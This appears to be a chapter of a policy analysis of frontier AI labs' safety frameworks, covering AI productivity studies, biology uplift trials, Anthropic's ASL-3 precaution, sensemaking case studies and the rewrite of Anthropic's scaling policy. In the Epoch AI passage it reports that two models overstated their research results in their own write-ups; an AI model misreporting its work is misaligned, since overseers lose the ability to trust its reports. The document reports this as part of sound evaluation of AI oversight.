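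These surveys are weak evidence about the exact size of the gain. The samples are tiny, colleagues who talk to each other all day do not give independent answers, and "productivity" could mean lines of code to one person and finished experiments to another. The median stayed at 100 per cent from one model to the next, which suggests that many people chose a round number to mean "about twice as fast". The April survey is more useful on the question of replacement. By then the threshold required AI to replace the whole research staff, and only one heavy user in 18 would hand over even a junior job, so the model very probably did not meet it.

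### Felt speed and measured speed

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, at least in the best-known experiment on the question. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran it at METR and published it as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks on large projects they knew well. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with AI.

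The slowdown no longer applies, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. In METR's February 2026 update, programmers from the first study took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less, although both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many participants had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. As the tools improve, fewer people will agree to work without AI, which the experiment requires for comparison.

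One finding from 2025 still holds: participants overestimated how much AI sped them up by nearly 40 percentage points. Anthropic's staff may not have been wrong by the same amount. They were using better models, often on new code, and some ran several sessions at once, which a study of single tasks would miss. But if 16 professionals could think AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, a lab should not base a decision on whether its staff feel twice or four times as fast.

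### Evidence from whole research projects and whole labs

Both companies' upper thresholds depend on AI having research ideas as well as coding quickly. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a bad sign for any lab that plans to let AI report on its own research. Two newer models came closer, but they already knew of the method, so their results are little evidence that they could have invented it.

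This is good evidence that those two models could not have replaced a research staff. The evidence comes from a single problem, though, and OpenAI has since released a stronger model. AI could also greatly speed up a lab without inventing anything, by running and debugging experiments that people think of.

The most relevant evidence for the acceleration test would be a lab's own record of its pace, and Google DeepMind offered some in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computation and investment in the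 organization. Under Anthropic's rules, an improvement with those causes would not count toward the test.

In an interview reported by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, seemed to say the opposite, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The evidence may have changed in the weeks between, or an executive promoting a product may have been less careful than the staff who wrote the report. Both statements could also be true if AI was contributing a great deal while progress from other sources slowed. Anthropic ruled out that case in July. To recognise it, Google DeepMind would need to know how fast it would have progressed without AI.

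## Deciding that a threshold has been reached when the evidence is unclear

A lab sometimes has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold when no measurement can settle the question. Its policy specifies who decides and what evidence they should see, but they still have to use their judgement.

### From test scores to a verdict

OpenAI starts by running automated tests on every covered model before deployment. For each test, staff choose in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The biology tests cover sensitive information about five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release. Staff then send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report with the results and anything that affects how to interpret them, such as a flaw in a test.

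The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which means slower and more expensive evidence, such as attacks by specialist testers or a laboratory study. OpenAI's leadership has the final say. The scores don't determine the verdict, because OpenAI wants a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Relying on judgment is sensible when tests are imperfect. But a deep dive is optional, and the group may stop if the scores stay below the chosen marks. A mark set too high could therefore end the inquiry before any expert looks at the model.

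Until February 2026, Anthropic used a different procedure, in which its staff had to argue in a Capability Report that a model was safely below the threshold. They had to show that they had identified the most likely and most serious threat models, that the model failed well-designed tests of the necessary skills, and that people with an attacker's resources could not get much better performance from it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and decided whether the argument was good enough. If they chose to release the model, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust saw the report and the decision before the release. Anthropic hoped to finish the testing and the decision within about a month.

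### Two burdens of proof

Suppose a model does well on every written test, but nobody knows whether it could guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. The lab can release it without safeguards if the rule requires them only for models shown to be dangerous, but not if the rule requires them for any model that hasn't been shown to be safe. Anthropic's 2025 rule took the second approach. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify an approach, though the company has sometimes taken the second one too, as with Astra's cyber abilities.

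A simple argument supports requiring labs to show that their models are safe. Let *p* be the probability that a model could give an attacker serious help, *L* the expected loss if it can and is left unprotected, and *C* the cost of safeguards that would prevent that loss. Protecting the model is worthwhile when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, a lab should act at a probability of one in a thousand, long before anyone could prove a danger. The argument is weaker if the safeguard is a halt lasting years, because *C* is then enormous and being unable to rule out a danger may no longer be reason enough to act.

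However, nobody knows *p* or *L* precisely. The people making the decision have to agree on what the evidence means before they can apply either standard.

### Sensemaking and the Mann Gulch fire

The organizational psychologist Karl Weick used the term sensemaking for the way people interpret confusing situations. In *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995), he argued that they notice a few cues, fit them to a familiar story and act on it. Their actions change the situation, and so change the cues they notice next. The story can be wrong, because it only has to be plausible enough to act on.

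Weick's best-known case, in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993), is a forest fire in Montana in August 1949. Fifteen smokejumpers (firefighters who parachute into remote country) landed near Mann Gulch expecting a "ten o'clock fire", one they could surround by ten the next morning. Weick argues that they kept interpreting what they saw to fit this expectation. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, stopped to eat, and one of the men took photographs, which suggested to the others that there was no hurry.

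Then Dodge saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was coming towards them through dry grass. He turned the men back uphill, told them to drop their tools and lit a second fire in front of them. He wanted them to lie down in its ashes, where the main fire would have nothing to burn. Nobody joined him. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two others escaped over the ridge. Thirteen men died, including a fire guard who had joined the crew on the ground. Weick argues that the crew believed the familiar story for too long. When they could no longer believe it, he says, they also lost their sense of being an organized team, and so they ignored an order that made no sense to them.

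Weick relied on Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire* (1992), and nobody can know what the men who died were thinking. There are also more physical explanations for the deaths. The fire scientist Richard Rothermel, who reconstructed the fire's spread in 1993, called the men's run "a race that couldn't be won". Whiteman and Cooper returned to the case in *Ecological Sensemaking* (2011) and argued for paying more attention to how well people read the land itself. These objections weaken Weick's account of why the men died more than his account of how they got into danger, because wind and a steep slope can explain why the men couldn't outrun the fire but not why they had been in so little hurry shortly before.

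### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The Mann Gulch crew had less than two hours, but a lab forms its view of a danger over several models and years. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes a more similar case.

Rubber rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers did not expect hot gas to damage these rings, but it did on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Engineers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol investigated, worked out how much damage a ring could take and still seal, and judged the risk acceptable. More damage appeared on later flights, some of it worse. Each time, the engineers reviewed the evidence and accepted a little more damage, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe landing seemed to confirm the previous decision. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance and found that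 the people involved were mostly following the rules.

The evening before Challenger launched in January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA's managers challenged their data, which were incomplete, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. A joint failed and all seven people on board died. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission that the engineers had been expected that night to prove the launch unsafe, when the usual practice was to prove it safe.

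Charles Perrow, another sociologist, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had attributed to culture what was really due to power. In his view, managers with a schedule to keep overruled worried engineers. The two explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Outside reviewers can help a lab whose staff have got used to a warning sign, but they won't help much if executives can ignore their findings.

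### Claude Opus 4 and the precaution of May 2025

Anthropic had to make this kind of judgement about biology in the spring of 2025, while preparing to release Claude Opus 4. In its most realistic test, participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people. The Institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

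In a small trial of Claude Opus 4, the control group scored 25 per cent and the group using the model scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's marker for needing stronger safeguards was 2.8 times the control score. The result fell short of that, and every participant still made critical mistakes. But reaching the marker would have taken a score of 70 per cent, which is within the 13-point margin that Anthropic gives for the result, so the trial was too small to establish whether the model had reached it.

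Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists this result alongside those of the quicker tests. The last column gives the best result available for models with only ordinary safeguards.

| Test | Point of comparison | Models with stronger safeguards | Models with ordinary safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a weapon | 2.8 times the control group | 2.53 times (Opus 4) | 1.70 times (Sonnet 4) |
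| First long virology task | 0.8 | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) | 0.76 (Haiku 4.5) |
| Second long virology task | 0.8 | 0.91 (Opus 4.6) | 0.64 (Sonnet 4) |
| Virology questions with images | Human experts: 22.1% | 48.3% (Opus 4.6) | 39.7% (Sonnet 3.7) |

On the image questions, even an older model that Anthropic considered safe to release with ordinary protection had beaten the human experts, and such a test can no longer separate a dangerous model from a harmless one. Ho and Berg (2025) raised this general problem soon after the release, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* They quote Anthropic, which called its next step a "precautionary and provisional action".

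In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards, but said it had not determined whether the model needed them. It kept the option of removing them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. It judged that it could still rule out the need for them in the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. If the rule had required proof of danger, Anthropic could have cited the 2.53-fold uplift measured in its bioweapons acquisition trial and released Opus 4 without the extra protection.

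Some readers were puzzled by the distinction between a model crossing a threshold and a company acting as if it had. A commenter on the critical forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wondered whether it meant that Anthropic had not technically broken an earlier promise. The distinction makes little difference to users, since the filters are the same in both cases. It matters more for the public record, because a company that hasn't said a model crossed the threshold doesn't have to defend that finding.

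### Reading the decision through Weick and Vaughan

On the first decision, Anthropic did better than the crew at Mann Gulch. Before anything had gone wrong, it stopped relying on the reassuring assumption that chatbots know a lot of biology but can't replace hands-on skill. When it released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had warned that its next models might need stronger safeguards, and it developed and tested them in the meantime. Dodge, by contrast, had to invent his escape fire on the spot and explain it to frightened men over the noise.

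Weick's point about actions changing the next set of cues applies less comfortably, because Anthropic's precaution removed much of its reason to find out how dangerous its newer models were. After May 2025, Anthropic gave the stronger safeguards to every model with similar or greater general ability, as measured by automated tests. It reserved the expensive planning trial for weaker models, where the result could still change the decision. This is a reasonable use of a budget, but Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model in February 2026, never went through the trial, and the report gives Opus 4's result instead.

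Vaughan's account raises a different suspicion, that Anthropic was normalizing a warning sign. When models began to pass the quick tests, Anthropic concluded that passing them did not show high risk, much as NASA's engineers had found reasons why a damaged ring did not mean an unsafe joint. The comparison is limited, since Anthropic strengthened its safeguards while NASA kept flying with the same joint. There are also good independent reasons to doubt the quick tests, as the trial with novices would show. Normalization would be a fairer charge if a later model did much better on realistic tests and the company's estimate of the risk did not change. In February 2026 that estimate, with safeguards in place, was "very low but not negligible".

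A lab that acts as though a model is dangerous must also apply its safeguards everywhere the model is used. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's blocking filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with its models. Outside vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. Still, its protections during that period were less complete than the company had described in its decision. It is unknown whether anyone had noticed and accepted the gap or nobody had looked.

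### The trial with 153 novices

Written tests can't show whether a beginner with an AI model could do the work at a laboratory bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

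Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, but they received a goal for each one and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

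The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four participants with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) did so, and the difference was not significant.

That result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The uncertainty range for the success rate with AI runs from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

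The smaller measures suggest some benefit from AI. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

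The participants' experience helps explain the modest effect. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners were unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, people using AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

A study done entirely on computers had very different results. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, reports that novices with AI beat an internet-only group on nearly all its biology tasks, and sometimes beat experts. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in putting knowledge into practice, which supports the labs that treat hands-on skill as a barrier. But in the laboratory study, over half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected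 to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. This gives some support to Brent and McKelvey, who doubt that the barrier is so high.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a stocked laboratory and never had to join the tasks into one project. But they got only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

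The trial doesn't prove that the models of 2025 were dangerous or that they were safe, so it doesn't settle whether they had reached a threshold. It could show that they were safe only if someone had first said how much help is tolerable, and a 2.6-fold increase might well be too much. That figure is close to Anthropic's 2.8 marker, but the two aren't comparable because the marker concerns scores for written plans.

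It is unknown whether this is the "extensive wet-lab trial" that Anthropic said in February 2026 it had supported. Some evidence suggests that it is. Hong and colleagues dated their paper six days before Anthropic's statement, and they thank four Anthropic employees for help with the study's design and operations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic works with other labs, helped fund the study. Its *Latest from the FMF* describes a wet-lab study of novices that it was funding, and calls it one of the most comprehensive of its kind. But Hong and colleagues also thank staff at five other companies, and they don't list Anthropic as a funder. Anthropic did not name its trial, so it could have supported another one whose results had not yet appeared.

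### Why the studies arrive late

Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, including designing the tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants got GPT-5 only in the last weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. The paper came out six months later, when Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6.

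The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading set of written biology tests. The co-author thinks the main shortage is of people who can run such a study, rather than money, and proposes trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests can be trusted. Labs would keep using the quick tests between trials. This would work for models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, but not for models whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't take them back.

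More frequent trials of this kind would still provide little evidence about the novel weapons threshold. Testing for that threshold would require teams of experts, who are harder to recruit than undergraduates, and original research, which is harder to score than a known procedure. For known weapons, a trial twice a year would at least show the trend. The results from summer 2025 do not show what the far more capable models of December 2026 can do.

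### A grey band instead of a line

The first policies, like OpenAI's 2023 example scenarios, assumed that someone could tell when a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic also planned to use evidence of a crossing to persuade other labs and governments to act, so the threshold was meant partly as a public warning.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and gave biology as its example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high, and slower studies had not settled the question. The Risk Report gives three reasons for the uncertainty: nobody knows how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about hands-on skill, and testers have to use harmless substitutes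 for the dangerous tasks.

Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed for long periods of doubt, but the company seems not to have foreseen how that doubt would affect everyone else. A company can put filters on its own model because it is unsure, but it is much harder to ask a competitor or a government to accept a large burden for the same reason. Anthropic concedes that its internal uncertainty made "a weak external case".

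Defenders of the policy can reply that its purpose was to prompt action under doubt, and for biology in 2025 this seems right. The rule required Anthropic to protect a model that it could not show to be safe, and the company did so without waiting another nine months for trial results that would not have settled the matter. If the precaution was unnecessary, the company wasted some computation and its model refused some questions from honest biologists. The novice trial's co-author likewise concludes that labs should build safeguards before a study shows an urgent need for them.

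This approach depends on two conditions. The first is that the people judging the evidence admit when their case for safety is weak, which outsiders can rarely check. METR reviewed a different part of the February report, on automated research, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its verdict of "very low" risk. This doesn't mean the biology verdict was wrong, but it does show that a company can be more confident than its published argument justifies.

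The second condition is that the safeguards are practical for the company. Anthropic could activate ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. For higher thresholds, its old policy suggested protection against the most capable states, which Anthropic now thinks may be impossible for one company to provide. If a rule requires such protection whenever staff are unsure whether a threshold has been reached, they have a strong incentive to conclude that it hasn't. Anthropic rewrote its policy before it had to apply the rule at that level.

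Labs could narrow the range of unclear results by deciding in advance what a result would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* shows one way to begin. Its forecasters judged that if a future version of the novice trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Their risk estimates moved closer together after they saw the actual results and each other's forecasts. Before its next trial, a lab could publish a similar statement of which results would lead it to add safeguards and which would let it remove them.

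## How commitments change when their assumptions fail

A frontier safety policy depends on predictions about the world as well as about AI. When Anthropic wrote the first such policy in 2023, it expected that it could tell when a model became dangerous, that governments would act on the evidence, and that somebody would be able to build the safeguards. In February 2026 it concluded that much of this had not happened and withdrew its promise to pause.

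### Three assumptions from 2023

Anthropic explained its original reasoning when it announced version 3.0, two and a half years after the first version, so its account may be tidier than the discussions at the time.

Anthropic had seen each capability threshold as a possible turning point for the industry. It planned to apply the safeguards to its own models, then use its evidence to urge other companies and governments to do the same. The plan depended on the evidence becoming clear at some point, which never happened in biology.

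Anthropic also hoped that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, the world would see the dangers and governments would help. This was a reasonable hope in September 2023, a few weeks before a British summit on AI safety and an American executive order on AI. By 2026, Anthropic reported, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and discussion of safety had gained little traction at the federal level in the United States. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require labs to publish frameworks much like Anthropic's own, but publishing a framework does not make every lab stop at the same point. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

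The assumption about safeguards held for ASL-3, where Anthropic built them at a reasonable cost. For the higher levels, Anthropic says it knew from the start that some protections, such as preventing misuse by states, might be impossible for one company. It still made them its own responsibility and relied on governments to make them achievable.

Anthropic's evidence that the required security was impossible is weaker than it looks. It cites a report by the research organization RAND that describes SL5, RAND's highest security level, as "currently not possible". But according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy would have required SL4 next, and the quotation does not show that SL4 is impossible. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, made the narrower claim that he saw no plausible way to protect models against state-backed thieves within about two years unless the company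 paused or prioritized security so heavily that the effect was the same. The safeguard may therefore have been possible if Anthropic had been willing to slow down, as its old policy required.

### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky published his account on the day of the announcement and said it was his own view, not Anthropic's. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. He therefore knows the subject unusually well but also has an interest in defending the result.

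Karnofsky thinks the drafters of 2023 set goals by asking in the abstract what protection would make the risk from a given threat low, rather than what a company could build in the time available. He had assumed that companies would object to anything unachievable, and that agreeing on what was desirable would be useful even if nobody could do it yet. He had not expected people to treat the results as hard promises that a company would keep on its own.

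He thinks the policy worked best where the goal happened to be ambitious but achievable. Making models resistant to jailbreaks required help from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without a public commitment, though he is unsure it was worth the effort. The results in security were mixed. Staff worked hard on a few measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, and he worries that they neglected duller improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. The ASL-4 goals seemed so remote that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

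That hope was shaky, because Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required a pause or slowdown, which Karnofsky thought could be extremely damaging to the company and do little for the public. He describes an "enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted it gone.

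This is rare testimony from inside a lab that the consequences of crossing a threshold put pressure on the people judging whether a model had crossed it. It is embarrassing for Anthropic, which makes it more believable, although it also supports the change Karnofsky wanted. The pressure is hard to detect from outside because it is sensible to ask for stronger evidence before a very expensive halt, and someone looking for an excuse not to halt would ask for the same thing.

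Anthropic reduced the pressure by making the consequences less severe. It could instead have let people who would not bear those consequences make the judgement, but it has moved only partly towards outside review.

Karnofsky and Anthropic also explain the timing of the change differently. Anthropic lists the political climate as one of three causes, along with unclear evidence and requirements it could not meet alone. Karnofsky says the lack of regulation was already known and the main reason for the change was to correct design flaws.

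### Two changes in the spring of 2025

Anthropic had begun to loosen its commitments before the rewrite. Its first policy required it to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one, which meant writing the ASL-4 tests before it reached ASL-3. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it activated ASL-3. Anthropic explained that thresholds do not fall neatly into levels, and promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

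The explanation is partly fair, since a model can be close to a biology threshold and far from one for research. But under the old promise, a lab entering one level would already know what would stop it at the next. The replacement requires staff to consider that question at the same point, but not to write down an answer.

The second change, described earlier, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May. The previous text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic officially attributed the change to its threat models, but Karnofsky adds that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it covered skilled employees with authorized access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Both reasons could be true, but Karnofsky's suggests that feasibility, as well as the threat, influenced the standard.

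Both changes came shortly before the old wording would have become burdensome. One possible explanation for this documented timing is an attempt to avoid that burden. Another is that people find a rule's faults when they are about to apply it, because that is when they read it closely. Both explanations fit the timing, so the dates can't show which is right. The March revision also added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons, which somewhat supports Anthropic's case.

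### From a duty to pause to public goals

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language. Anthropic now argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if a careful lab stops while others continue, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful lab loses its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

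The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. SL4 security, for example, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Reports described earlier instead of promising to pause.

The Roadmap lists goals on which Anthropic will publicly grade itself. They include experimental projects in extreme security, a way of attacking its own safeguards that finds more flaws than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, and central records of all important development work, which AI would search for signs of misconduct by people or models. Anthropic says that these are not hard commitments, but that it will try not to lower a goal simply because it failed to reach it.

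Karnofsky compares a lab's commitments to a runner's goals. Someone trying to beat a personal record over five kilometres will run faster than someone trying to set a world record. The comparison works for goals where every improvement helps, but less well for stopping a determined state from stealing a model's weights, because a lab that makes most of the necessary security improvements may still lose them.

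In a Risk Report, Anthropic describes the risk it finds instead of arguing that it has met a standard. It promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Anthropic could therefore report a high risk and continue anyway. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would alarm anyone as much as a pause would, and they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

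They also point out that the default has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong protections and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker protections and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or it has a clear lead. The difference is greatest when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the old policy then kept the strong protections in place and the new one does not require them. Anthropic expects to lack this information often, so the default will often determine which protections apply.

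Williams and Freund still came to prefer the rewrite to the alternatives they could see. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used its escape clause when the time came, but that would have rewarded staff for arguing that the extra risk was small even when it wasn't. Instead, it dropped the promise openly and added other measures. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause very likely, so they felt they were losing less than other critics did.

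This reasoning is persuasive about the pause, but Anthropic had other options. Williams and Freund themselves suggest easier promises that it could have kept whatever its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for the regulation that would solve it.

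### Competitors written into the rules

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both include clauses that are small scenario exercises. The drafters imagined how a competitor might behave and decided in advance what that behaviour would justify.

| Policy | Imagined situation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
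| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a competitor has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, on three conditions |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Anthropic delays as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
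| Anthropic, 2026 | Strong evidence shows that every competitor at that level can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Anthropic matches or exceeds their protection, delaying if necessary |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, available at similar cost | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it, without promising to delay |

Anthropic's 2026 scenarios do not cover the case where Anthropic is level with a competitor that has poor safeguards. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors have strong protection, and neither condition holds here. Yet Anthropic gave this kind of race as its reason for rewriting the policy. In April 2026 it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the scenarios do not cover, which leaves the decision to the company's leaders at the time.

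Both promises to delay also apply only to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one past its automated research threshold. A model that could help design a new pathogen but could not replace Anthropic's researchers would not trigger either promise, however far ahead the company was.

Karnofsky thinks these clauses have fairly small benefits and drawbacks and mainly signal Anthropic's intentions, and he does not defend them very strongly. A lab can rarely know how well a competitor protects its models, or even how capable its unreleased models are. He also did not want Anthropic bound to a costly delay that nobody thought was a good idea.

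OpenAI's clause has stricter conditions. To lower its safeguards, the company must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must say publicly that it is lowering them. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to prove it. This last condition stops OpenAI from dropping to the level of the least careful lab, but it allows safeguards that are only slightly better.

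OpenAI also lets competitors affect its decisions in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The three conditions do not apply to this step, so if the group judged that baseline risk was already high, it could accept weaker safeguards without invoking the clause.

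These rules all rely on marginal risk, the risk a lab adds beyond what other developers' models already pose. The concept makes most sense for misuse, because a terrorist who can already get an unguarded model from one company gains little from an equally capable one from a second. It makes less sense for models that act dangerously on their own, because one lab's accident does not prevent another's. Suppose each of five labs runs an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent, nearly five times the risk from a single lab, yet each lab could truthfully say that most of this risk came from the others.

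Anthropic has set extra requirements for using this marginal risk argument. If it relies on the argument when the industry's overall risk is high, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can normally approve themselves.

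### Promises that people relied on

The angriest critics of the rewrite objected more to how Anthropic had treated the old policy than to the new one. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their evidence, much of it from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Odysseus. He says some also told him that the company aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't.

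He also cites a written exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered a complaint that the policy did not make clear when the company would actually pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the passage about pausing and called such criticism lazy. He added that Anthropic had committed to work out, by the time it reached ASL-3, the conditions under which it would pause after that. This appears to be the promise that Anthropic dropped in March 2025. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. His reply can be read that way, but someone who asked when a company would pause and got this answer would naturally take it as a promise.

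Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, largely conceded the point. He thinks the new policy is better because precise thresholds set years in advance led to poor priorities. But he agreed that many of his colleagues' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far firmer than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised the more serious possibility that Anthropic's people had used the promises to dismiss critics, recruit staff who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas accepted that the policy had helped somewhat with recruitment. He disagreed about regulation because he saw the promises as a trial run that would make similar laws more likely. Nobody has shown that voluntary promises replaced laws, but if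 they did, the harm would be much greater than a loss of trust.

Karnofsky defends the revision, arguing that people should judge such changes by whether they improve the policy, without presuming that loosening it is dishonourable. If people punish every correction, he says, companies will hide their mistakes or keep harmful rules. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but he denies that it could do so at any time, since the rewrite took him about a year.

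The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. He wants the company to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks it would be strange to stop only because of an ill-judged promise. He argues that Anthropic should never have published such a policy and should answer for doing so. Mowshowitz also gives the company credit for admitting the change before it had to break the promise in practice.

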